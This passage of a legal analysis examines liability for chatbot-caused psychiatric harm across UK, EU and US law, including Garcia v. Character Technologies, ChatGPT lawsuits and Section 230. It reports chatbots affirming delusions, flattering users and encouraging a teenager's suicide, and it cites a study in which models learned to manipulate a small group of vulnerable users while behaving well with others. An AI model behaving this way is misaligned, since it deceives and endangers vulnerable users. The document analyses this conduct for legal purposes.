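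LexBlog confirms that the directive does not apply in England and Wales. But some EU product law, including the rules on product liability, remains in force in Northern Ireland under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement on trade there. CMS's *Product Liability reform* reports that Northern Ireland will implement the new directive by the same deadline. A user in Belfast could then have a strict liability claim where a user in Liverpool who had the same conversation with the same chatbot would not.

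#### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims over AI. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault caused what its AI system produced or failed to produce. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so negligence claims in the EU still depend on each country's law.

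Losing the presumption matters less for psychiatric injury than it may seem, because the claimant would still have had to prove that the chatbot's replies caused the illness. The presumption would only have connected the company's carelessness to those replies.

### The four claimants under each regime

The table assumes that each claimant used a chatbot in a browser and can prove both a defect and causation. The last column also assumes that they live in an EU country that has implemented the directive, and that the developer released the chatbot after 9 December 2026.

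| Claimant | Consumer Protection Act 1987 | Law Commission's proposals | Directive 2024/2853 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult with a delusional disorder | Probably fails, because the chatbot is not a product | Should succeed, unless the new framework sets an unusually high threshold | Succeeds |
| Estate and family of the teenager who died | Probably fails for the same reason | Should succeed | Succeeds, with amounts set by national law |
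| Parent with depression | Probably fails, and the rules on secondary victims are a second obstacle | Depends on whether the new framework keeps those rules | Depends on how national law treats relatives |
| Dependent user with no illness | Fails, because there is no product and probably no personal injury | Fails unless the new framework covers harm short of an illness | Fails, because there is no medically recognised damage |

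## What makes a chatbot's design defective

Even where a chatbot counts as a product, a strict liability claimant must prove that it was defective. American judges have done the most to work out what makes a chatbot defective, though so far only in pretrial rulings.

### Expectations, risks and warnings

American product liability is mostly state law, and the states use two main tests for a defective design.

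Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. A kettle whose handle comes off when the kettle is full fails this test. Florida, where Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, kept the test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), and plaintiffs there do not have to show that the manufacturer could have chosen a safer design.

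Under the risk-utility test, jurors weigh the dangers of a design against its benefits. In many states the plaintiff must identify a reasonable alternative design, one that would have reduced the danger without costing too much or making the product much less useful. A table saw sold without a blade guard would probably fail the test if a guard cost a few dollars and still let people cut wood.

California allows plaintiffs to use either test. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about an injured loader operator, the California Supreme Court held that once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors can consider how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for consumers. Placing this burden of proof on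 the manufacturer helps plaintiffs considerably in chatbot cases, because the developer has most of the evidence.

The same court limited the consumer expectations test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), about a driver whose ankles broke when a wheel collapsed in a crash. Jurors can use the test only if they know from everyday experience how safe the product should be, and few people know how a wheel should behave in a collision. OpenAI could argue that few people know how a language model should be trained, either. The families could reply that nobody needs an expert to know that a homework helper should not encourage a 15-year-old's suicidal thoughts. They would have more trouble proving that flattery is a defect, because many consumers now expect it from chatbots. Oddly, the test makes a danger less of a defect as more people hear about it.

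A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning. Under *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), a manufacturer in California must warn of risks that it knew about or that the best scientific knowledge of the time would have revealed. The plaintiff also has to show that a warning would have made a difference. A notice at the bottom of the screen that the chatbot can make mistakes does not cover the risk that long conversations might reinforce a delusion. But a better warning might not help someone who is already deluded, since they may take it as part of a plot against them. A warning to a parent before a child opens an account is more likely to work.

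### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The leading ruling on a chatbot's design is *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Judge Anne Conway was deciding the defendants' motion to dismiss, so she assumed that Garcia's allegations were true.

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app was then rated suitable for children aged 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and to one that presented itself as a licensed therapist. Within a couple of months he was addicted. He withdrew to his bedroom and left the school basketball team. A human therapist, who did not know about the app, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. His parents confiscated his phone in February 2024. Five days later he found it and told a character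 he loved that he could come home to her right away. The character urged him to, and he died by suicide moments later.

Character.AI argued that it provided a service, not a product. Judge Conway accepted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products. For example, they had rejected a product claim by a mother who said a video game had inspired her son's killer. But a Florida court had treated the taxi app Lyft as a product when a plaintiff alleged that its design had distracted a driver.

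Garcia complained about both the chatbot's content, including sexual messages and remarks about suicide, and the app's design. She alleged that the app did not check ages, gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and gave its characters human mannerisms such as "Uhm" and an imitation of someone typing. Judge Conway let the product claims proceed so far as they arose from defects in the app, and not from ideas or expressions within it. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's replies as protected speech.

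The failure-to-warn claim also survived. Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. The defendants objected that she had not alleged that she usually read warnings, but the judge found no legal authority requiring that allegation.

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Character.AI's founders had developed an earlier chatbot model, LaMDA, while working at Google. Under Florida law, a company can be liable for the resulting harm if it makes a defective component, or if it plays a substantial part in integrating a component into a product and the integration makes the product defective. Google would not have been liable just because Character.AI used technology similar to what Google had published. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its own technology, and that the app could not have run without Google's cloud hardware.

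The judge also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly assisted Character.AI. The claim required actual knowledge of a defect, not just a careless failure to find out. Google had refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and some of its employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a model's text. Those allegations supported an inference that Google knew the later product was defective. The reasoning could matter to other companies that supply models or computing power, particularly if their staff have written about the risks.

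Only Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed completely, partly because the conduct was directed at her son and she was not present.

In early 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. The ruling does not bind other judges. Eric Goldman warns in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that such early wins may give plaintiffs false hope, but he also raises the possibility that plaintiffs' lawyers will "overrun and extinguish the AI industry".

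### Later chatbot cases

The next important ruling will probably come from California's coordinated proceeding, No. 5431, which is still at an early stage. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 lawsuits by 1 December and that whether ChatGPT is a product or a service is still a central question. OpenAI says it is a service. If Judge Schulman agrees, the plaintiffs will have to rely mainly on negligence.

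Judges have made procedural rulings in other cases. In April 2026 Chief Judge Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that a similar suit in state court was not enough reason to pause or dismiss a federal suit over the Soelberg killing. He was not sure the state case would resolve everything, Courthouse News reports in *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

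The same month, a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), alleges a design defect, failure to warn, and negligent entrustment, a claim usually brought against someone who lends a car to a driver they know to be dangerous. OpenAI had already suspended the man's account. A judge ordered that it stay blocked while the case continued and that OpenAI hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The judge did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective.

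OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### What the social media trials decided about design

Social media cases have got further. In 2023 the Los Angeles Superior Court held that social media platforms are not products, but allowed users to sue for negligence. In November 2025 a California judge refused to decide the cases without a trial and sent three of them to juries as test cases (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*).

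The following March a jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* compares the verdict to the early tobacco cases and argues that California should now extend product liability to platform features. That would change the law, because the verdict rested on negligence. The verdict still shows that plaintiffs may be able to win a claim over a chatbot's design even if Judge Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a service. But they would have to prove that OpenAI was negligent, without the benefit of *Barker*, which puts the burden of justifying the design on the manufacturer.

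Meta's August 2026 settlement, which Bernard and Hendrix describe as a landmark, decided nothing about design.

Design is easier to separate from content on social media than in a chatbot. Autoplay works the same way whether a video shows a cookery lesson or a fight, and someone other than the platform usually made the video. With a chatbot, the company's own system produces the words that allegedly caused the harm.

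### Where design ends and content begins

A missing age check is plainly a design matter because it can be described without mentioning the chatbot's replies. A memory feature and a message inviting the user back are nearly as clear. A reply telling a man that his neighbours really are sending him coded signals is much harder to classify.

Many of the Californian allegations are of the harder kind because they concern what ChatGPT wrote. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarises them as claims that ChatGPT reinforced delusional beliefs, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about self-harm.

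OpenAI could rely on *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people picked and ate poisonous mushrooms after consulting an encyclopaedia, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeal court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable, because the claim was about the book's ideas, not its paper and ink. But the court accepted that an aeronautical chart can be a product, since pilots use it as a tool, much like a compass. It suggested that software might also be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed to produce.

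The families can argue that training choices are design choices. No employee wrote the replies, but employees chose which kinds to reward and how much weight to give each measure of success. Those choices made some kinds of reply more likely in every copy of the model, so a bad choice fits the definition of a design defect. Engineers can measure the effect over thousands of conversations and change it by retraining, just as they can measure and adjust a car's braking distance.

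The objection is that this argument has no obvious limit. Training produces every sentence a chatbot writes, including a bad poem, a wrong date and an unpopular view of a war. If training is design, each of these is a product feature, and the rule in *Winter* would protect a printed encyclopaedia but not a chatbot that gave the same wrong answer. Judge Conway's reasoning does not solve this problem. She said Sewell's harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", but every harmless conversation also depends on how the company built the app.

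The Habib case in San Francisco shows why the limit matters. According to The San Francisco Focal, the family alleges that after 15-year-old Mathias mentioned a book about the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor, introduced existential ideas and romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers. Many of the same ideas appear in library books, and nobody could sue over those books as defective products. The family's better argument is that ChatGPT offered the ideas unprompted and, when Mathias then asked whether he should kill himself, neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone.

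A workable approach would treat a measurable tendency as design and a single reply as content. A plaintiff would have to show that the model endorsed delusions often enough to be a pattern, and that a different training choice would have reduced how often it did so. A single bad reply would be evidence of the tendency but not proof of it. A developer whose model gave one bad answer in a million would usually escape strict liability, while one whose model regularly agreed with paranoid users would have to defend its training.

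This approach still requires someone to judge content, by deciding which beliefs a chatbot should resist. Most people would agree that it should resist a user's belief that the neighbours are sending coded signals, but they would disagree about a user who says that God has spoken to her. A jury in such a case could end up deciding how sceptical a chatbot should be about religion.

### How training for approval produces flattery

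Sycophancy is the best example of a tendency that comes from training. The Californian plaintiffs' allegations include "sycophantic design", according to The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

Chatbot sycophancy begins with people's preferences. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed comparisons in which people had chosen the better of two replies. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply they chose. Human judges and the models trained to imitate them sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

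Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. In an idealised version of a common method:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (*p* / (1 − *p*))^*k*

Here *p* is the proportion of comparisons in which people prefer the reply that agrees with them, and *k* is how hard the developer pushes the model towards high-scoring replies. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to agree or disagree, people prefer agreement 60% of the time, and *k* is 10. The odds of agreement become 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1, so the model agrees about 98% of the time. Nobody asked for a model that nearly always agrees, but the developer chose *k* and whose approval to measure.

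The effect can also be limited to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Real users may respond differently, but the experiment suggests that average test results can hide manipulation of a small group.

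### OpenAI's April 2025 update

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o is the best-documented example from a widely used product. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025, and users soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising absurd business plans and endorsing a decision to stop taking medication. The company began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said memory could sometimes make the sycophancy worse.

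OpenAI's tests for deciding whether to release a model did not include one for sycophancy. The company had relied partly on a trial in which a small number of users seemed to like the new version, but the trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because people tend to like flattery. OpenAI concluded that releasing the update had been a mistake and said it would treat sycophancy as a reason to block future releases.

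This account fits negligence better than a plan to make users dependent. But Bernard and Hendrix explain that the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 cite the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence that the company was trying to increase engagement and make users dependent. The difference hardly matters for strict liability, because a design can be defective regardless of what the company intended.

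The previous version of GPT-4o is strong evidence that a safer design was feasible, because OpenAI already had it and restored it within days. But this evidence helps only people harmed by the update, which was in use for less than a week. Adam Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before the update's release, so his parents have to show that earlier versions were defective too. The family in *Shamblin* may be able to make a broader comparison. McGuireWoods explains that they allege ChatGPT caused their 23-year-old son's illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o. If an older model would have replied more safely to the same messages, it could serve as the alternative design.

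California's rules of evidence may also help the families. Courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a company's later safety improvements to prove negligence, because that might discourage improvements. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that this rule does not apply to strict liability, and let jurors hear that a manufacturer had switched to a stronger metal after an accident. If ChatGPT is a product, the families could therefore use OpenAI's later safeguards to argue that its earlier design was defective. If it is a service, they could use them only for narrower purposes, such as rebutting a claim that the safeguards were impossible.

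### What a safer design would have cost

A plaintiff could propose several changes, and the usefulness each would sacrifice varies a great deal.

| Possible change | What it would reduce | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Give users' ratings less weight in training | Flattery in all conversations | Some users would like the replies less |
| Test for sycophancy before release | The chance of releasing a bad version | Slower releases |
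| Check users' ages | Children's exposure to a chatbot meant for adults | Adults would have to give up some privacy |
| Switch to a more cautious model when a user seems to be in crisis | Harmful replies to people at risk | False alarms |
| Limit memory or very long conversations | The build-up of a shared false belief | Long projects would lose their context |

In 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls, reminders to take breaks and a system for sending sensitive conversations to more careful models. This suggests the changes were technically feasible, although it does not prove they would have worked in 2024.

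Test results also suggest that developers can reduce sycophancy while keeping a chatbot useful. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to under 6%. It acknowledged that such reductions can lower user satisfaction, but said the model had improved in other ways. In October it reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 92% of difficult test conversations about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, compared with 27% for the August version. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were hard, so the remaining 8% is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

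Long conversations remained a problem. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025) reported that its Claude Opus 4.5 model responded appropriately in 86% of extended test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. But when Anthropic had its new models continue old conversations that had already become sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time. Anthropic attributed the difference to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. All these models have since been replaced. None was available to the people in the first Californian suits, so the results are only indirect evidence of what OpenAI could have done for them.

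Independent research also supports the trade-off between warmth and accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to be warmer and found that their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warmer models were more likely to endorse users' false beliefs, particularly when the user sounded sad. A developer could use this study to argue that a colder chatbot would comfort lonely people less, while a plaintiff could use it to argue that the developer had chosen warmth at the expense of accuracy.

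Some users value a chatbot's warmth. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, so many people complained that the company restored the old model for paying subscribers within days. Jurors would have to decide how much weight to give that preference. It is weak evidence that flattery benefits users, because people in Cheng and colleagues' experiment gave higher ratings to the sycophantic replies that hardened their views of a personal conflict.

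The drawbacks of a crisis detector depend on what the chatbot does after a user is flagged. Suppose the detector flags 90% of users with signs of psychosis or mania and 1% of everyone else. On OpenAI's October 2025 figures, it would correctly flag about 500,000 people a week and wrongly flag about 8 million. Ending all those conversations would be a serious loss, but if the chatbot merely became slower to agree with claims about persecution or special powers, most of the wrongly flagged users would barely notice.

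### Designs that harm a few and help many

A chatbot that helps nearly everyone can still have a defective design. Under the risk-utility test, jurors normally compare the product with a safer version of the same product, so the benefits that both versions provide do not count. OpenAI could not defend a sycophantic model by pointing out that ChatGPT helps people write code, unless a less sycophantic model would write worse code.

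In the earlier hypothetical, a careless version of a chatbot causes five extra cases of delusional disorder per 100,000 users each year. If the average case does $200,000 of harm, that comes to $1 million a year per 100,000 users, or $10 per user. The design passes a strict cost comparison only if whatever makes it more dangerous is worth more than $10 a year to the average user. The example shows that the harm from a rare illness can outweigh the benefit of a small convenience, though jurors do not have to calculate this way and many would find it cold.

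Chatbot developers would prefer the rule that California applies to prescription drugs. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that makers of these drugs are not strictly liable for a drug's design if they prepare it properly and warn of the dangers they know or should know about. The court feared that strict liability would keep useful drugs off the market. The comparison with chatbots is weak because a regulator approves each drug and a doctor decides who should take it, while anyone can open a chatbot, even during a manic episode.

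Even a tiny risk may require a warning. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a man caught polio from a vaccine. The vaccine's risk to adults was about one in a million, but their risk of catching polio without it was similarly small. A federal appeals court held that he should have been warned so that he could choose whether to take it. A chatbot user with a history of psychosis could make the same argument, since a warning would be easy for the developer to add and might persuade the user, or their family, to limit the conversations.

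Of the four example claimants, the family of the teenager who died would have the clearest design claim in California, because they could rely on both the lack of an age check and the chatbot's replies. The adult with delusions would depend much more on persuading a judge that sycophancy is part of the design. The dependent user could point to features that are plainly part of the design, such as memory and messages inviting people back, but would struggle to prove serious enough harm. The parent's own claim would still fail under California's bystander rule.

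## Whether generated replies are third-party content or protected speech

Under American law, developers can argue that someone else supplied the chatbot's words or that the US Constitution protects those words as speech. Either defence could end a claim even if the chatbot was badly designed and made the user ill. English law has weaker versions of both.

### What Section 230 protects

Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996. A New York court had recently held the online service Prodigy responsible for its users' posts because Prodigy moderated its message boards. The ruling gave other companies a reason not to moderate. Under Section 230, courts may not treat the provider of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. If a man posts lies about his neighbour on Facebook, the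 neighbour can sue the man but not Meta.

The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), written by the nonpartisan staff who advise Congress, divides the defence into three elements:

1. The defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service.
2. The claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker.
3. The claim is based on information from another information content provider.

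A chatbot website easily meets the first element, which covers almost any service that lets several people use a server. Whether it meets the other two is debatable.

The third element depends on who counts as an information content provider. *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996) defines the term as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information online. Because partial responsibility is enough, two parties can both be providers of the same sentence, and the statute does not protect a company for words it helped to create.

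Many courts ask whether the company contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), about a flatmate-finding website that asked subscribers for their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to limit which listings they saw. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Section 230 did not protect the site from liability for this system, but did protect it from liability for discriminatory comments that users wrote in a blank box for describing the flatmate they wanted. Four years later the same court held that the site had not broken housing law, so a company that loses the Section 230 defence can still win the case.

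The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes two other cases that help show when immunity applies. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a man complained that a Google search result made it look as if he had been involved in a child indecency case. Google was immune because it had only removed spaces and changed the font of other people's text. In *FTC v. Accusearch*, a website that paid researchers to obtain confidential telephone records and then sold them was not immune, even though other people had supplied every record.

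### Who writes a chatbot's reply

The simplest argument against immunity is that a chatbot can produce a paragraph that appears nowhere in its training material and that no one outside the company wrote. Because the developer trained the model, the developer seems at least partly responsible for creating the paragraph.

During the 2023 oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, US Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect AI chatbots, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*. He pointed out that AI can write poetry, which goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content. The statute uses those four verbs to describe the software it covers. His remark was not a ruling, and the court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

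The two legislators who wrote the statute agree with him. *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026) quotes one of them, former congressman Chris Cox, as saying that when someone challenges content ChatGPT has created, "Section 230 will not be a defense". Courts give little weight to what legislators say about a law decades later, but the wording of the definition supports their view.

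The argument for immunity under Section 230 is that everything in a chatbot's reply comes from other people. In March 2023 the lawyer Jess Miers wrote that ChatGPT "is entirely driven by third-party input" because it responds to a user's prompt with patterns from text that others published. Two federal trial courts had already held that Section 230 protects a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, since these only reflect what other people have written, and a language model also works by predicting the next words.

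This argument would wrongly imply that a newspaper article isn't the reporter's own, because the reporter learned English from other people's sentences and writes in response to an editor's request. It also leaves out the second stage of training, in which the developer rewards some kinds of reply and discourages others. Miers has since changed her mind. She told Brown that chatbots express their developers' own editorial framing, which makes the developers at least partial creators of the replies.

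A narrower argument is that a chatbot is a neutral tool. Courts have protected algorithms that recommend harmful posts if the algorithms treat those posts like any others. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, argue that a generative tool should have the same protection, because its output depends on what the user asks for and it works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful. This argument is reasonable when a fraudster orders a fake advertisement. It is less convincing when the user is a man with a delusion, who has no unlawful purpose. He complains that the developer trained the tool to agree with people, and a tool that tends to confirm a user's beliefs is not neutral.

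The developer might instead argue that the chatbot is itself the other content provider, but the definition requires a "person or entity", and a chatbot is neither in law. The law professor Eugene Volokh has also objected that immunity for the developer would leave the injured person with no one to sue. The victim of a harmful Facebook post can at least sue the user who posted it.

### How judges have applied the statute to generated text

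*Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Character.AI did not raise Section 230 as a defence against Megan Garcia. A researcher who worked on her side took this as a sign that the company thought the defence would fail. OpenAI, by contrast, included Section 230 among its defences in its November 2025 answer to the Raine family's complaint. No appeals court appears to have decided whether the statute covers a chatbot's replies, and the Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* notes that no court has explicitly extended it to generated text.

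The closest ruling, *Bouck v. Meta Platforms* (2026), concerns advertisements. Investors had lost money on a Chinese penny stock after clicking on fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the fraudsters had used a Meta tool that rewrites advertisements with generative AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of the decision by Chief Judge Richard Seeborg in San Francisco. He relied partly on an experiment in which a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an advertisement about earning 10% a week. The tool added a question about whether readers were tired of living paycheck to paycheck. Judge Seeborg accepted that Meta's tools would not have written such lines without the fraudsters' "inspiration", but held that the language was "still the creation of Meta".

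On the same day, the judge dismissed a similar suit, *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms*, in which the investors complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the fraudsters' advertisements to more people. Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) compares the two decisions. Goldman thinks *Bouck* may mean that Section 230 protects text a model copies word for word from its sources or the user, but not new text.

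Judge Seeborg still dismissed the investors' suit in *Bouck* in June, because a federal securities fraud statute barred their state-law claims if Meta had made the false statements itself. That statute is irrelevant to psychiatric injury. His reasoning about Section 230, though only part of a pretrial ruling, could matter more because he is also the judge in the federal suit over the Soelberg killing.

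Other cases may test the point. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) describes a suit in which three Tennessee teenagers allege that xAI's chatbot Grok turned photographs of them into sexual images. Some companies have won without relying on the statute. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, cites *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), in which a radio host sued over false statements by ChatGPT and a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI under ordinary defamation law.

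### Four kinds of reply

The arguments lead to different results for different replies. The Congressional Research Service quotes scholars who place generative products on a spectrum, from a search engine that retrieves text to an engine that creates it.

Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder asks a chatbot about her medicine. It searches the web and quotes a forum post that tells people to throw their tablets away. A forum member wrote the harmful words, so Section 230 would probably protect the chatbot's developer, as it protects a search engine. If the chatbot adds that this is good advice, Section 230 would not protect the developer from liability for that statement.

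If the chatbot summarises the post faithfully, the wording is new but the harmful content comes from the forum. The developer could compare itself to Google in *O'Kroley*, though rewriting a passage is a bigger change than removing spaces. The defence should fail if the summary leaves out the member's warning that stopping suddenly is dangerous, because the omission makes the summary harmful. In *Wolf River v. Google*, which the Daily Journal discusses, a company alleges that Google's AI summary contained claims about the company that appeared in none of the cited sources.

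A character that one user writes for others to talk to is harder to classify. On Character.AI, a user might create a prophet who tells followers to distrust their families. The written description is third-party content, much like the text users typed into the blank box in *Roommates*. But the prophet's replies to a particular teenager are new text from the company's model, as the advertisements in *Bouck* were. The company's defence is strongest when the character's creator specified the harmful behaviour in detail and the model added little. Even then, the creator's involvement does not by itself protect the company, because two parties can share responsibility for the same words.

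The replies that matter most in psychosis cases are those that affirm a delusion. If a man tells a chatbot that his neighbours are sending him coded signals, the developer could argue that he is the "other" content provider under Section 230 because he typed the idea himself. That argument might work if the chatbot only repeated his words. But if the chatbot agrees with him and offers him a code for reading the signals, it adds content that he did not supply. When those additions are what allegedly made him worse, the developer has contributed materially to the harm, and Section 230 should not protect the reply.

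### Claims about something other than publishing

A claimant can also attack the second element by showing that the claim does not treat the company as a publisher. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), two sets of parents sued over a car crash that killed their sons. Snapchat had a filter that displayed the user's speed, and many users believed the app would reward them for going over 100 miles an hour. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not apply because the parents were suing Snap as the designer of a dangerous product, and their claim did not depend on who had written any message.

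The same reasoning would support a claim about a missing age check by the family of the teenager who died, but it would help the adult with delusions only if a judge treated sycophancy as part of the chatbot's design.

### Appeals and proposed legislation

Section 230 has been valuable to internet companies largely because it ends cases early, but a recent ruling has made it less useful for that. Defendants normally can't appeal until a case is over, though they can immediately appeal some orders that deny them immunity from being sued. In the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Meta tried to use that exception after a judge rejected part of its Section 230 defence. The court dismissed the appeals in August.

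Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Section 230 stories*, explains that the court treated the statute as a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit. He thinks this removes its main benefit, which was getting bad claims dismissed before they became expensive. Under the ruling, if a trial judge in a western federal court rejects the defence, a chatbot developer could face years of discovery before an appeal, which would increase the pressure to settle. The ruling does not bind the Californian state courts handling the coordinated cases. There, OpenAI could ask an appeal court to intervene early, but the court could refuse.

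The wider trend also favours claimants. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) summarises an article in which two of the firm's lawyers find that courts are increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 at the dismissal stage.

Congress could settle the question but has not. In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which Senator Ted Cruz blocked. Proskauer's *Generative AI Providers Subject to Reduced CDA Immunity Under Proposed Legislation* (2023) explains that the bill would have removed most Section 230 immunity whenever a claim "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence".

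Brown argues that a blanket exclusion would be a mistake, because some small companies would withdraw useful tools and because a user may have worked hard to get around reasonable safeguards. The second problem does not require immunity, since courts can already consider misuse when they decide causation and divide the blame. But the bill was worded so broadly that, read literally, it might have removed protection from a search engine that used generative AI only to choose which genuine forum post to display.

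### The Online Safety Act

The UK has no equivalent of Section 230. Its main law on harmful online content, the Online Safety Act 2023, instead requires companies to assess the risk that people will encounter illegal content on their services, reduce that risk, and protect children from some content that is legal but harmful, including material that encourages suicide. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

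The Act does not give injured users a general right to damages. English courts let people sue for breach of a statutory duty only if Parliament intended that, and detailed enforcement by a regulator usually suggests that it did not. All four example claimants would therefore have to rely on negligence or another existing claim. A breach of the Act could still be useful evidence in those claims. If Ofcom's guidance recommended a precaution against content about suicide and the developer ignored it, a judge would expect the developer to explain why.

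Parliament designed the Act mainly for social media and search engines, so it covers chatbots unevenly. Ofcom explained its position in an open letter in November 2024, after the death of Megan Garcia's son and reports that users had made chatbots imitating two dead British teenagers. The Act applies to services that let users share AI-generated material with each other or create chatbots for other people to use. It also applies to generative tools that search several websites, and it sets separate duties for tools that can produce pornography.

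These rules do not cover some private conversations. A chatbot is outside the Act if it talks only to one user at a time, does not search several websites and cannot produce pornography. The Act therefore covers a companion app on which people publish their own characters, but may not cover one that offers only the company's characters. It can also apply to ChatGPT's web search without applying to a conversation in which ChatGPT simply agrees with the user.

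The gap became a political issue in January 2026, when people used Grok to make sexual images of real women and children. Ofcom opened an investigation into X, the social network where many of the images appeared, but said it could not investigate the creation of images on the separate Grok service. The following month the government promised to apply the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers.

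The Crime and Policing Act 2026 deals with this mainly by letting ministers amend the 2023 Act through regulations, to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content. The effect on a particular chatbot therefore depends on those regulations.

The change may do little for people whom a chatbot made ill, because the new power concerns illegal content. Telling a man that his neighbours are sending him signals, for example, is not a crime. Even encouragement of suicide, which is one, is hard to classify when a model produces it, because the crime requires intent. Under the 2023 Act, the relevant state of mind for an automated message is that of whoever controls the software, and a developer will rarely have intended anyone's death. The new power also gives users no right to damages.

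### Hosting and publication in English law

The nearest English equivalent of Section 230 is the hosting defence in the Electronic Commerce Regulations 2002. A company that stores information for a user does not have to pay damages for it if the company does not know the information is unlawful and removes it quickly once it finds out. The defence covers only information "provided by a recipient of the service", so it covers a character description that a user wrote on a companion app but not the replies that the company's model generates. The UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025) also concludes that operators of AI lack the protection that hosts of user content have.

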